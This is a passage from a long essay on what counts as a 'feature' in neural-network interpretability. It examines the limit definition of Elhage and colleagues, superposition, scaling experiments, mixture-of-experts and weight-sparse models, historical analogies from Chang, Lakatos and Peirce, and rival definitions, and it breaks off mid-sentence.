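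Neurons that respond to a single word are another candidate. They were the most common kind of recurring neuron in GPT-2, and many words have several meanings. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, earlier work on mixed neurons had not examined whether the inputs that activate them share a word form. A neuron that fires on "die" in both English and German looks mixed if a researcher counts meanings, but not if they count spellings. If it recurs in every large network, the restated definition treats the spelling as the feature. That seems reasonable, and it shows how recurrence could correct a researcher's initial judgment that a neuron is mixed.

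Other mixtures should not recur across seeds. Those that Lecomte and colleagues studied come from chance overlaps in the starting weights, so a different seed should produce different mixtures. Shi and colleagues warn that a mixed response doesn't by itself reveal its cause. Comparing seeds could help, since a mixture that appears in every run probably comes from the data or the architecture.

There is little direct evidence about neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that recurring neurons "usually have clear interpretations", which supports the reply. But "usually" allows for exceptions, and a neuron whose strongest activations are easy to interpret may also respond weakly to other things. Recurrence across seeds therefore probably removes accidental mixtures but not systematic ones.

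Removing the systematic ones requires larger networks or dictionaries. Peng and colleagues explain why extra room might help by comparing a dictionary's entries to words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to combine it with a second invented word, "nosidewalk". With enough room for both "tree" and "sidewalk", separate words work better. The argument applies only if each thing sometimes appears without the other. If two things always appear together in the data, no amount of room will separate them, and for that data they count as one feature.

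### When a network is large enough

This makes the definition depend heavily on the phrase "sufficiently large", which is open to an objection of its own.

1. The definition applies to networks above some size but doesn't specify the size.
2. Whenever a supposed feature has no neuron, a defender can reply that the network is still too small.
3. So no observation can count against the claim that the feature will eventually get one.

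In that case, "sufficiently large" means only "large enough for features to have neurons", and we learn nothing about networks from the definition. The comparison with calculus doesn't help much. Someone who proves that a sequence tends to zero normally gives a rule for finding the point after which its terms stay within a given margin of zero. Elhage and colleagues give no such rule for how large a network must be.

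Researchers can avoid the circularity by predicting in advance how large a network must be for a feature to get its own neuron. They would first define the family of networks by fixing the architecture, the data, the scaling of weights and learning rates, and how depth and training time increase with width. They would then measure the size thresholds for a few important features and extrapolate. Suppose the features ranked 10th and 100th in importance get their own neurons in networks of 1,000 and 30,000 neurons. If the threshold rises by the same factor of 30 at the next step, the 1,000th feature should get its neuron at about 900,000. The researchers could predict beforehand that most runs at 300,000 will lack this neuron and that at least 90% of runs at 3 million will have it. If fewer than 90% of the runs at 3 million have it, the prediction is wrong, even if the neuron appears at 30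 million.

For this to work, the ranking has to come from something other than the neurons. If researchers infer a feature's importance from the fact that it has a neuron, they can't then use importance to predict the neuron. They could instead remove the information about a property from a small network's activations and measure how much worse the network's predictions become on inputs with that property. This works even if the property has no neuron.

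A defender could still blame a failed prediction on the ranking. That excuse is plausible for one feature but much less so for hundreds, because the same ranking has to predict all their thresholds. A failure would refute only the predicted threshold, though, since no finite set of experiments can rule out a larger threshold.

Peng and colleagues' work on dictionaries is a good example of this approach. They assumed that atomic features exist and predicted from this that a broad entry lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Most researchers expected entries only to become more specific, so the prediction could easily have failed, but it held in several cases. However, their theory also contains a vague term. It requires an "appropriate" number of active entries, so a defender could blame any failure on the wrong number. In their main experiments, that number rose from 32 in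 the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When the smaller dictionaries also had 128 active entries, broad entries no longer disappeared and returned. Another of the theory's predictions, that many entries in small dictionaries persist in all the larger ones, still held with 128 active entries throughout.

### Features by assumption

The toy model starts from a list of features, which stand for the neurons of an imagined larger network. Because researchers choose these features in advance, the model's results can't show that a real larger network would have neurons for them. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features"* notes that in the toy model paper and most of its successors, features are "just assumed to exist".

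This is correct, and the toy model should be read as a conditional claim that if a network needs to store many sparse features of unequal importance, it will store them in certain ways. We can then test those predictions on real networks. Elhage and colleagues call this their "best validation" and list four matches. Real networks have mixed neurons. They also have clean neurons, often in the same layer as mixed ones. In InceptionV1, a larger share of neurons are mixed in later layers, as the model predicts if later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely mixed, and that layer may have to distinguish many rare cases, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

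These matches are fairly weak evidence because researchers already knew that networks had both mixed and clean neurons, and chance overlaps in the starting weights could also explain this. The trend with depth is more informative because it depends on rarity, but early and late layers differ in many other ways.

A better test would be to train two copies of a language model on text that differs only in how often one property occurs, such as dialogue scattered at random among other subjects. According to the toy model, neurons that respond to dialogue should be less mixed in the copy trained on more of it. If they were not, that would count against applying the toy model to real networks.

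The assumption of sparsity also makes the list of features less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose that cats and cars each appear in 1% of pictures, independently of each other. Cat+car and cat−car are then each nonzero in about 2% of pictures, almost always the same ones. Describing a picture of a cat takes one active item from the list "cat, car" but two from the list "cat+car, cat−car". A preference for descriptions with few active items is therefore a reason to choose the first list, which algebra alone did not provide.

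Such a preference doesn't mention neurons or larger networks. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar move in independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals. Its users often assume that hidden sources generated the data, but they can instead define the method as a search for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. Similarly, one could define features as the items in the sparsest accurate description of a layer, which Peng and colleagues proved to be unique under certain assumptions. This would break the circle completely, but the statement that large networks dedicate neurons to features would then become a hypothesis that might be false, rather than a definition.

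### Temperature before thermodynamics

Anyone who keeps the limit definition still has to choose a cut-off, a set of inputs and a family of networks. Some circularity remains because, in practice, researchers will make these choices partly so that examples they already consider features, such as curve detectors, qualify.

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes a similar circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early users of mercury thermometers assumed that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To test this, they would have had to compare the expansion with the true temperature, which they needed a thermometer to measure. The choice of liquid mattered, because mercury and alcohol thermometers that match at the freezing and boiling points of water give different readings in between.

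People first judged temperature by touch. They trusted the first instruments because the readings broadly agreed with what felt hot or cold, and later used the instruments to correct touch. If you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bath, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, and people trust it over their hands. Chang calls this gradual self-correction "epistemic iteration".

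In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault judged types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air thermometers.

Comparing training runs is a similar test. A dictionary entry that forms in only one run out of twenty fails it, whatever the true features are. Interpretability researchers first looked for properties they recognised, but they have also begun to correct that starting point by studying neurons, where they found patterns they had not thought of, such as fine detail next to blur.

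But instruments can also agree because they share an error. Physicists eventually had an independent check on their thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and air thermometers came close to that scale. Features have no such independent standard yet, although Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem might lead to one. Temperature was also easier in one respect, because a bath has only one temperature, while researchers have to work out how many features a network has.

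The comparison also assumes there is one right answer to approach. Williams and colleagues question this assumption, which they call "the One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the correct one. On this view, feature splitting need not be a problem, and researchers should choose whichever units suit their purpose.

Part of this is compatible with the limit definition. A large network could have neurons for both dogs and breeds, much as Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary has entries for food, potatoes and hash browns. However, whether a neuron recurs doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. If the units still differ between networks and between dictionaries as they get larger, that will favour Williams and colleagues' view.

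### Revising the definition

Elhage and colleagues expected to revise their definition, and they cite Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* on why rethinking definitions matters in research. The book follows an imaginary class discussing Euler's rule that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then proposes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

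Another pupil objects that such a thing is not really a polyhedron. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring", because it protects the rule by excluding the counterexample. A more useful response is to find the step of the proof that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest out flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. The rule should therefore cover only solids that can be flattened in this way, and the counterexample has made the rule more precise.

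Defenders of the limit definition face the same choice with "social security", which had no clean neuron in any of the Pythia models. They could reply, as a monster-barrer would, that compound words are not real features or that the models were too small. Or they could find the step of the theory that fails. Here that step is the assumption that competing features sometimes occur together, which suggests making that assumption a condition of the definition. The footnote's condition on the importance curve was too weak and needs a similar repair.

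Researchers have had to revise their units even in tiny networks they could study completely. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features"* recounts three successive explanations of one layer in a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Researchers first argued that the layer multiplied sines and cosines, without explaining how. The post's author then proposed that it did so by subtracting two approximate squares, since (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy. Later work found that the layer was approximating an integral. Anyone who had taken the squares to be the network's features would have had to abandon them.

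Each new condition makes the limit definition easier to defend but may reduce what it covers. If most of the properties that language models represent rarely occur together with their competitors, or differ in frequency but not in importance, the repaired definition would apply to only a small part of a language model.

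## Features that stay in superposition at every observed size

The definition might fail to cover some features, such as those for minor public figures. Elhage and colleagues note that language models can answer questions about people of very modest prominence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up much less than one in a million tokens of text. They think models represent more such people than they have neurons. If so, no existing language model has a dedicated neuron for most of these people, and the feature "mentions this person" exists only in superposition.

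This argument has gaps. Nobody has counted the people, and a model may be able to answer questions about someone by combining "Dutch", "physicist" and a surname, without representing that person as one item. The chess program could likewise move its knights without a direction for "how knights move". Even if the model does have a direction for each person, whether "mentions this person" is a feature depends on networks far larger than any that exist. Elhage and colleagues express only "the hope" that a sufficiently large model would have dedicated neurons for properties that researchers have so far seen only in mixed neurons.

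### Why experiments cannot settle it

A single white raven proves that some ravens are white and refutes the claim that all ravens are black. The limit definition combines these two kinds of claim, since it requires that *there is* a size such that networks of *all* larger sizes usually have the neuron. So no single result can prove or refute that a feature meets the definition, whether or not the neuron turns up.

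Experiments could still lead researchers to the right answer. Suppose they train ever larger networks and always predict that the latest result will hold at all larger sizes. If networks above some size always have a neuron for the person, the researchers will be wrong only a finite number of times, though they will never know that they have made their last error. If there is no such size, the neuron may keep appearing and disappearing, and the researchers may keep changing their prediction.

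A proof could establish more than observations can, but it would need a theory that uses the data and the training procedure to predict which neurons form at each size. Peng and colleagues have something like this for dictionaries, under strong assumptions, but nobody has it for the neurons of a language model.

### Peirce's diamond

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth in a similar way. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he wrote that a true opinion is the one "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He also raised the objection that some facts are lost for good, such as the contents of ancient books that no longer exist. Investigators will never agree on what those books contained, yet they contained something. Peirce replied that investigation *would* settle any meaningful question if people carried it far enough.

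Another of Peirce's examples shows more clearly how much a claim about what "would" happen can establish. A diamond forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. In 1878, Peirce treated whether it was hard as a matter of how we choose to speak. In *Issues of Pragmaticism* (1905), he took this back and held that the diamond really was hard, because it would have resisted scratching. There are good grounds for saying it would have, since it was crystallised carbon and other diamonds with the same structure do resist scratching.

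As with the untouched diamond, the claim that a large enough network would give a minor public figure its own neuron needs support from things people have observed. The obvious candidates are properties that already have neurons, such as curves, but these differ from minor figures in ways that matter here, whereas one diamond is much like another. Curves are common in photographs and appear alongside many other things, while a minor figure is rare and seldom appears alongside most other features. Features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference.

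Features for individual people may differ mainly in how often texts mention those people, and the toy model gives no size threshold for features that differ only in frequency. So the inference from curve features to person features is weak, and the toy model gives some reason to expect it to fail.

### Which larger network?

Even a definite claim about what a larger network would do must specify the imagined conditions. Suppose that only twelve training texts mention a certain person. If the network grows while its training data stay the same, it might memorise the twelve passages without needing a neuron that represents the person.

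The data could grow too, but then the definition has to specify where the new text comes from. A natural idealisation is an endless supply of text from the same distribution. If the person's name makes up one in every 100 million tokens, 300 billion tokens contain about 3,000 mentions and 30 trillion contain about 300,000. But the distribution of real text changes over time. Interest in the person may fade, and the next 30 trillion tokens may contain no mentions.

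Training time has to grow as well. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Adam Jermyn and colleagues trained networks on features of very unequal frequency, and the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. The networks were still learning rare features, which hardly affect the average loss. A researcher who stops training when the loss stops falling may therefore miss the monosemantic neurons that form later.

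The person could be a feature under one rule for how data and training time grow with the network, and not under another. Asking whether something is a feature therefore requires specifying the rule, though this doesn't make the definition meaningless.

### Three responses

One response is to withhold the word "feature" from anything researchers have seen only in superposition. This is honest as long as they call such cases "undecided" rather than "not a feature". Otherwise "mentions this person" would become a feature on the day somebody built a large enough network, even though nothing inside today's models had changed. Elhage and colleagues used their AlphaFold example to point out the same fault in the human-centred definition.

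If only properties with established neurons count as features, an auditor has very little to examine, because so few neurons recur across training runs. An audit limited to those properties could truthfully report no feature for deception even though the model had a direction for deception and used it, so the auditor would still have to search the properties whose status as features is undecided.

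Another response is to extrapolate the size threshold from smaller networks. In the largest pair of Pythia models that Dravid and colleagues compared, about 5,000 of 98,304 neurons matched. If we generously assume that these neurons represent the 5,000 most important features and that our public figure ranks five-millionth, then with Dravid and colleagues' exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, the person would get a neuron once the network had between 2 billion and 100 billion neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons in its MLP layers.

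A range of 2 to 100 billion is of some use, but it assumes that the trend continues across a factor of at least 20,000 in size, which it might not. If language models are in strong superposition, features get their own dimensions only once there are about as many dimensions as features, and researchers could not see this change coming by studying small networks. Extrapolation is much safer for properties just beyond the current size limit, where researchers can train the next size up and check.

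The last response relies on an imagined network, so nothing has to be built. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The inputs of their toy model stand for this larger network, and one example of such an input is a token that refers to a specific famous person. A direction in a real network could then count as a feature if the imagined network has a neuron for it.

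This reading suits an auditor better, because it concerns what the existing network is doing rather than what a different one would learn. But a real network may approximate several larger ones. One might have a neuron for each person, while another has neurons only for nationalities, occupations, periods and parts of names, and represents each person as a combination of these. Both might reproduce a layer's activations quite well, but "mentions this person" would be a feature only in the first.

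The two candidates predict different mistakes. If each person has a separate direction and the directions overlap roughly at random, the model should sometimes confuse people who have nothing in common, such as a Dutch physicist and a Peruvian goalkeeper. If people are combinations of attributes, it should mostly confuse one Dutch physicist with another. Researchers could also edit a direction and check whether the model's answers change for one person or for everyone who shares an attribute. Such tests could rule out some of the imagined networks, though they wouldn't narrow the possibilities to one.

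Whether the small network contains what the large one would represent also depends on which methods we allow for reading the imagined neuron's activity from the real layer. Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of a decoder, a rule for recovering the features from a layer's activations. In their example, two features share one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A sensible restriction would be to allow only decoders that the network's own later layers could implement.

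### Building networks that share less

Researchers can try to design networks in which features are less likely to share neurons, instead of waiting for larger networks. Jermyn and colleagues ran the simplest experiments of this kind. In their main task, a network had to recover 512 features from a random compression into 64 dimensions. Each feature was present in one input out of 64, and the network had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features. To test a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time, and called the neuron monosemantic if a single feature produced more than 99.9% of its total response.

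Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the cutoff. At low rates, many neurons stayed mixed. Starting the neurons with strongly negative biases, so that they were inactive at first, also produced mostly monosemantic networks. These networks still had about 64 mixed neurons, which fired for most features and seemed to adjust the network's confidence in its output.

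This result fits poorly with the limit definition. Two networks had the same size, data and loss, but whether a feature had its own neuron depended on the learning rate. The networks had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but the task didn't require it. The result fit the definition somewhat better when the networks had to compute absolute values as well as recover the features, because the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.

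### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a much stronger constraint on small language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron had only a few connections. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

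The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One of its units is positive after either kind of opening mark, and another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.

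That second unit can be described as one feature, the type of quotation mark, or as two features that never occur together and point in opposite directions, like the pairs the toy models produced. A sparsity constraint evidently doesn't remove the problem of counting features.

How these models change with size matters more for the limit definition. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When Gao and colleagues widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits got smaller and the predictions got better, which is encouraging. However, a small circuit can still use neurons that aren't dedicated to one concept. Only some of the units they checked responded to a single thing across the whole dataset, and the circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several units that also did other work. They suggest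 that much wider models might fix this, or that a little superposition might always be useful.

Some results also suggested that the trend may not continue. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger, which works against the trend if data are supposed to grow along with the network. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

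The weights in weight-sparse models may also be easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers use this design because it saves computation. Elhage and colleagues predicted that it would also reduce superposition. An ordinary layer computes every neuron for every token, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature is mostly wasted. If the model can skip neurons it doesn't need, such a neuron takes little computation, and there is less benefit in having features share neurons.

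Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, measured superposition in toy models with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions, which they divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. An ordinary network stored several features per dimension when features were sparse, but with more experts the number fell towards one. The features shared dimensions less largely because the networks with experts left most of them out, storing only about as many features as they had dimensions. These networks also had losses 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the ordinary network, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that directions overlap less, so their result doesn't show that features lined up with neurons.

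Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, repeated Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probing on neurons in 12 full-sized language models, using 58 properties, including parts of speech and elements of code. In mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often identified a property almost perfectly, while in ordinary models it usually did much worse. The advantage was larger in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter. Total size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since OLMoE, with 7 billion parameters, did better than an ordinary model of the same size from the same family.

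The test favoured the experts, though. Herbst and colleagues trained and scored each probe only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If an expert receives a tenth of all French text, a neuron that identifies French perfectly within that tenth gets a perfect score, even though it misses the other nine-tenths. The samples could also be small, since they started with 5,000 tokens per property and an expert that received an eighth of them had only about 156 in its test set. OLMoE also has more than 1,000 experts from which to pick the best score. The trend with sparser routing is still some evidence for Elhage and colleagues' prediction, but the near-perfect scores probably overstate how many neurons are dedicated.

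Sharing may also have moved from neurons to experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used entries from sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for features and found the 20 entries that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They sorted descriptions of these entries into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 entries would fall into one group if an expert handled a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were random. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, so a typical expert handles many unrelated subjects, though fewer than expected by chance.

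Lasy and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for neurons. Unrelated subjects rarely come up together, so one expert can handle several without interference between them. Developers also usually penalise a model for using its experts unevenly, which can force the router to spread a single subject over many experts. A mixed expert may still contain clean neurons, but this explanation suggests that when one kind of unit no longer needs to be shared, another kind may need to be.

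### Constrained networks as evidence about ordinary ones

A neuron that appears only under a sparsity constraint may reflect the constraint more than the data. The clearest case is the ParityTransformer, from *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026). Before each MLP layer, this model must express its activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large fixed list. The researchers generated these directions with a formula that makes any two of them nearly perpendicular, rather than learning them from data, because they hypothesized that *any* such list would produce interpretable features. Their largest model has 1.3 billion parameters and takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability.

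The hypothesis held up fairly well. On tests such as sparse probing, the model's units did at least as well as those of a sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary model. But if almost any list of directions will do, finding an interpretable unit at one of them is weak evidence about which directions an ordinary network would use. Training still determines which properties get a unit, which could be informative if the same properties appeared under different lists and kinds of constraint. Features also still shared directions. Mack and colleagues found that the positive and negative activations of a single direction usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they counted each direction as two features.

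A constrained unit is better evidence if researchers can connect it to an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues did this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with learned "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, both models received a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's unit for the type of mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The success is partly due to the training, which optimized the two models to work with each other's activations. The test also shows only that the ordinary model has a direction for the type of mark. This supports the reading in terms of an imagined larger network, but not the claim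 that a larger ordinary network would have a neuron for the type of mark.

Another of their results is harder to attribute to the method. In a sparse model without bridges, the circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested takes an average over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody had trained to resemble the sparse one. The two kinds of model may therefore use similar algorithms, whether or not they have similar neurons.

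For the limit definition, the most useful experiment would be to relax the constraint gradually while making the networks wider. If a unit remained after the constraint was gone, it would no longer depend on the constraint. If it always disappeared before then, however wide the network, it would be a product of the constraint. A model trained only on Python code is of no use for studying minor public figures, but large mixture-of-experts models already exist and can answer questions about many obscure people. Researchers could rank a few thousand people by how often the training data mention them and look for a neuron for each, scoring it on all text and not just on the tokens that its expert receives. If such neurons reached steadily further down the ranking as models grew, extrapolating to the remaining people would be much more reasonable.

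## Hard cases and rival definitions

Elhage and colleagues chose curve detectors to illustrate their definition, but it isn't obvious which feature a curve detector represents. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of these neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The feature could be a curve at one orientation or orientation as a whole.

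### One orientation or the whole family

Each of the ten neurons detects curves in only some orientations. Curves more than 45 degrees from a neuron's preferred orientation produced its most negative inputs, which the ReLU set to zero. Whether each orientation is a feature depends on what happens in larger networks.

Suppose a network has evenly spaced curve neurons and each training run puts the first one at a random angle. Ten neurons are 36 degrees apart, so the chance that one lies within 5 degrees of a given orientation is 10/36, or 28%. With 33 neurons the chance is 92%, which is enough for the "usually" reading if that reading allows a 10% failure rate. If the number of curve neurons keeps growing, every orientation eventually counts as a feature, including both 40 and 41 degrees, even though the neurons for these two would fire on almost the same pictures.

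If each neuron also responds to a narrower range of angles as the network grows, no particular range continues to have its own neuron, as with the dictionary entries that tile a circle. The definition then yields no curve features. It would yield exactly ten only if larger networks kept ten neurons at the same ten angles.

There is some evidence that ten is too few. The ten neurons leave gaps in the orientations they cover, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors in the same network that are not individual neurons, including one that fills a gap. A wider network might give these their own neurons. Cammarata and colleagues had also noticed the gaps, and found that "double curve" neurons help to fill them. These neurons respond to two different orientations, much as some neurons respond to both cats and cars.

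Even the claim that these neurons are dedicated to curves depends on how strictly "dedicated" is defined. One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand for a single neuron, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation. The true share is probably higher, because some of the rest came from curves too subtle for the labeller to notice.

### Days of the week

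In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. They grouped sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from each group alone. In GPT-2, one group produced a circle of the days of the week in calendar order, and others produced circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

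The researchers then tested whether models use such circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They edited a layer at the word for the starting day, moving the model's position on the circle to a different day and replacing everything else in the layer with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with one from a prompt about the new day. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do this task.

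No neuron can be dedicated to the circle, however large the network is. A neuron's activation is a single number. If it changes smoothly around the circle, it has to return to its starting value, passing back through the same values, so at least two positions have the same activation. We could amend the limit definition to require a dedicated subspace, a set of dimensions that no other feature uses. But a neuron for cats and a neuron for cars together also form a dedicated two-dimensional subspace, so we would also need a rule for telling one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones.

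Recent work casts doubt on whether the weekday circle is one feature. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moves them towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved the activations by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size to those of clock times.

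They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. Pushing them equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. When the prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either.

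When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. This would fit the limit definition, because a larger network could have one neuron for Monday and another for Tuesday. But they point out that weekdays are especially likely to give this result because there are only seven. The same experiment with colours or ages might not give it.

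### A shortcut that larger networks drop

Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients than others, and its scanner prints a mark on its X-rays. Small networks trained to detect pneumonia learn to rely partly on this mark and have a neuron for it. Larger networks detect pneumonia so well from the lungs that the mark adds nothing, and they have no such neuron. Under the "usually" reading, the mark is not a feature, even of the small networks that use it.

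Elhage and colleagues' toy model doesn't cover this possibility because it gives every feature a fixed importance. Here, the mark's importance depends on what else the network can detect, and that importance has to fall to zero. If the mark still improved predictions slightly, the footnote to the definition would lead us to expect a neuron for it in a large enough network. So a shortcut that keeps helping on the training data would count as a feature, and making the network larger would not by itself remove it.

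A network can also stop using a shortcut and still represent it. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) tinted small pictures of clothing with ten colours and trained five networks at each of six levels of how well the colour predicted the type of clothing. Even when the colours were random, and so useless for the task, a simple classifier could read them from the networks' activations. Finding the X-ray mark in a large network's activations therefore wouldn't prove that the network still relied on it. The experiment didn't vary the size of the network, so it doesn't show whether larger networks drop shortcuts.

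### A property found in only one network

One hard case is a neuron that makes a model give false answers about one subject but is missing from retrained copies. Under the limit definition, whether it represents a feature depends on where it came from, even though the model's answers could be the same whatever the origin. If somebody poisoned the training data, large networks trained on the same data would probably develop the neuron too, and the property it represents would be a feature relative to that data. If somebody edited the weights directly, or the neuron formed by chance, retraining wouldn't reproduce it and the property would not be a feature.

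Networks can differ like this without any tampering. Engels and colleagues cite research on small networks that learned modular addition by two different algorithms, called "clock" and "pizza". If, at every size, 60% of training runs produced one algorithm and 40% the other, the intermediate quantities found in only one of them would fail the "usually" test, and every network would rely on quantities that would not count as features.

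### Parts that do not split further

The definition that Engels and colleagues propose doesn't mention other networks. They start with a very broad idea, in which a feature is any function that assigns a list of d numbers to some of the possible inputs. They then call a feature *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, the list divides into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

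- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** b is exactly zero for some fraction of the inputs on which the feature is active, and not for the rest.

The latitude and longitude of a place are an example of a separable feature. Dog breed, with one axis per breed, is an example of a mixture, because a dog of one breed scores zero on all the other axes. A feature that is neither separable nor a mixture is *irreducible*.

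A continuous circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are not independent, since a point at the far right can't also be at the top. It isn't a mixture either, because a straight line crosses a circle in at most two of its infinitely many points. But if the weekdays are seven exact points on the circle, a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. The weekday circle is then a mixture under a literal reading of the definition, like the dog breeds.

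Real data never meet these conditions exactly. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent for towns, because at some longitudes most latitudes are ocean. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that a and b share under any rotation. The second is the largest fraction of the data that fits into a narrow band around a line (or, in more dimensions, a flat surface). With the band width they used, an evenly filled ring would score 22% on the second measure, seven equally common points on a ring 29%, and seven breeds on seven axes 86%. This score separates rings from breeds but hardly distinguishes a filled ring from seven points on one.

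Curve orientation would be a single irreducible feature if a network stored it as a point on a circle. InceptionV1 instead stores it in ten neurons, each of which is at zero for most orientations, so the neurons form a mixture that splits into ten features.

This definition applies to a single network, requires no human concepts and allows features with several dimensions. It would cover both the X-ray mark and the neuron for false answers. But it can't exclude cat+car, because a single number has no parts to split, so every one-dimensional function is irreducible. Bereska and Gavves avoid this problem by defining features more broadly, as units that can't be decomposed into simpler independent factors. Cat+car fails that test if cats and cars occur independently, but applying the test requires knowing that cat and car are the factors to look for.

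Engels and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses. Their scores give a degree of reducibility that may be subjective, and the definition is purely statistical, so it doesn't depend on whether the network uses the feature. In GPT-2, the weekday group ranked ninth of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. The researchers don't know why they found so few other high-scoring groups they could interpret.

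### Useful units

Wattenberg and Viégas prefer to define a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation. This definition covers a curve, a weekday and the intermediate steps of the clock algorithm. It also covers the X-ray mark for as long as it is useful to the network. Like Engels and colleagues' definition, it applies to one network at a time and doesn't depend on what people understand.

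It gives up precision, because neither "unit" nor "useful" has a definition. Another part of the same paper shows how hard units are to count. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current one, so that

new vector = current word + A × previous word,

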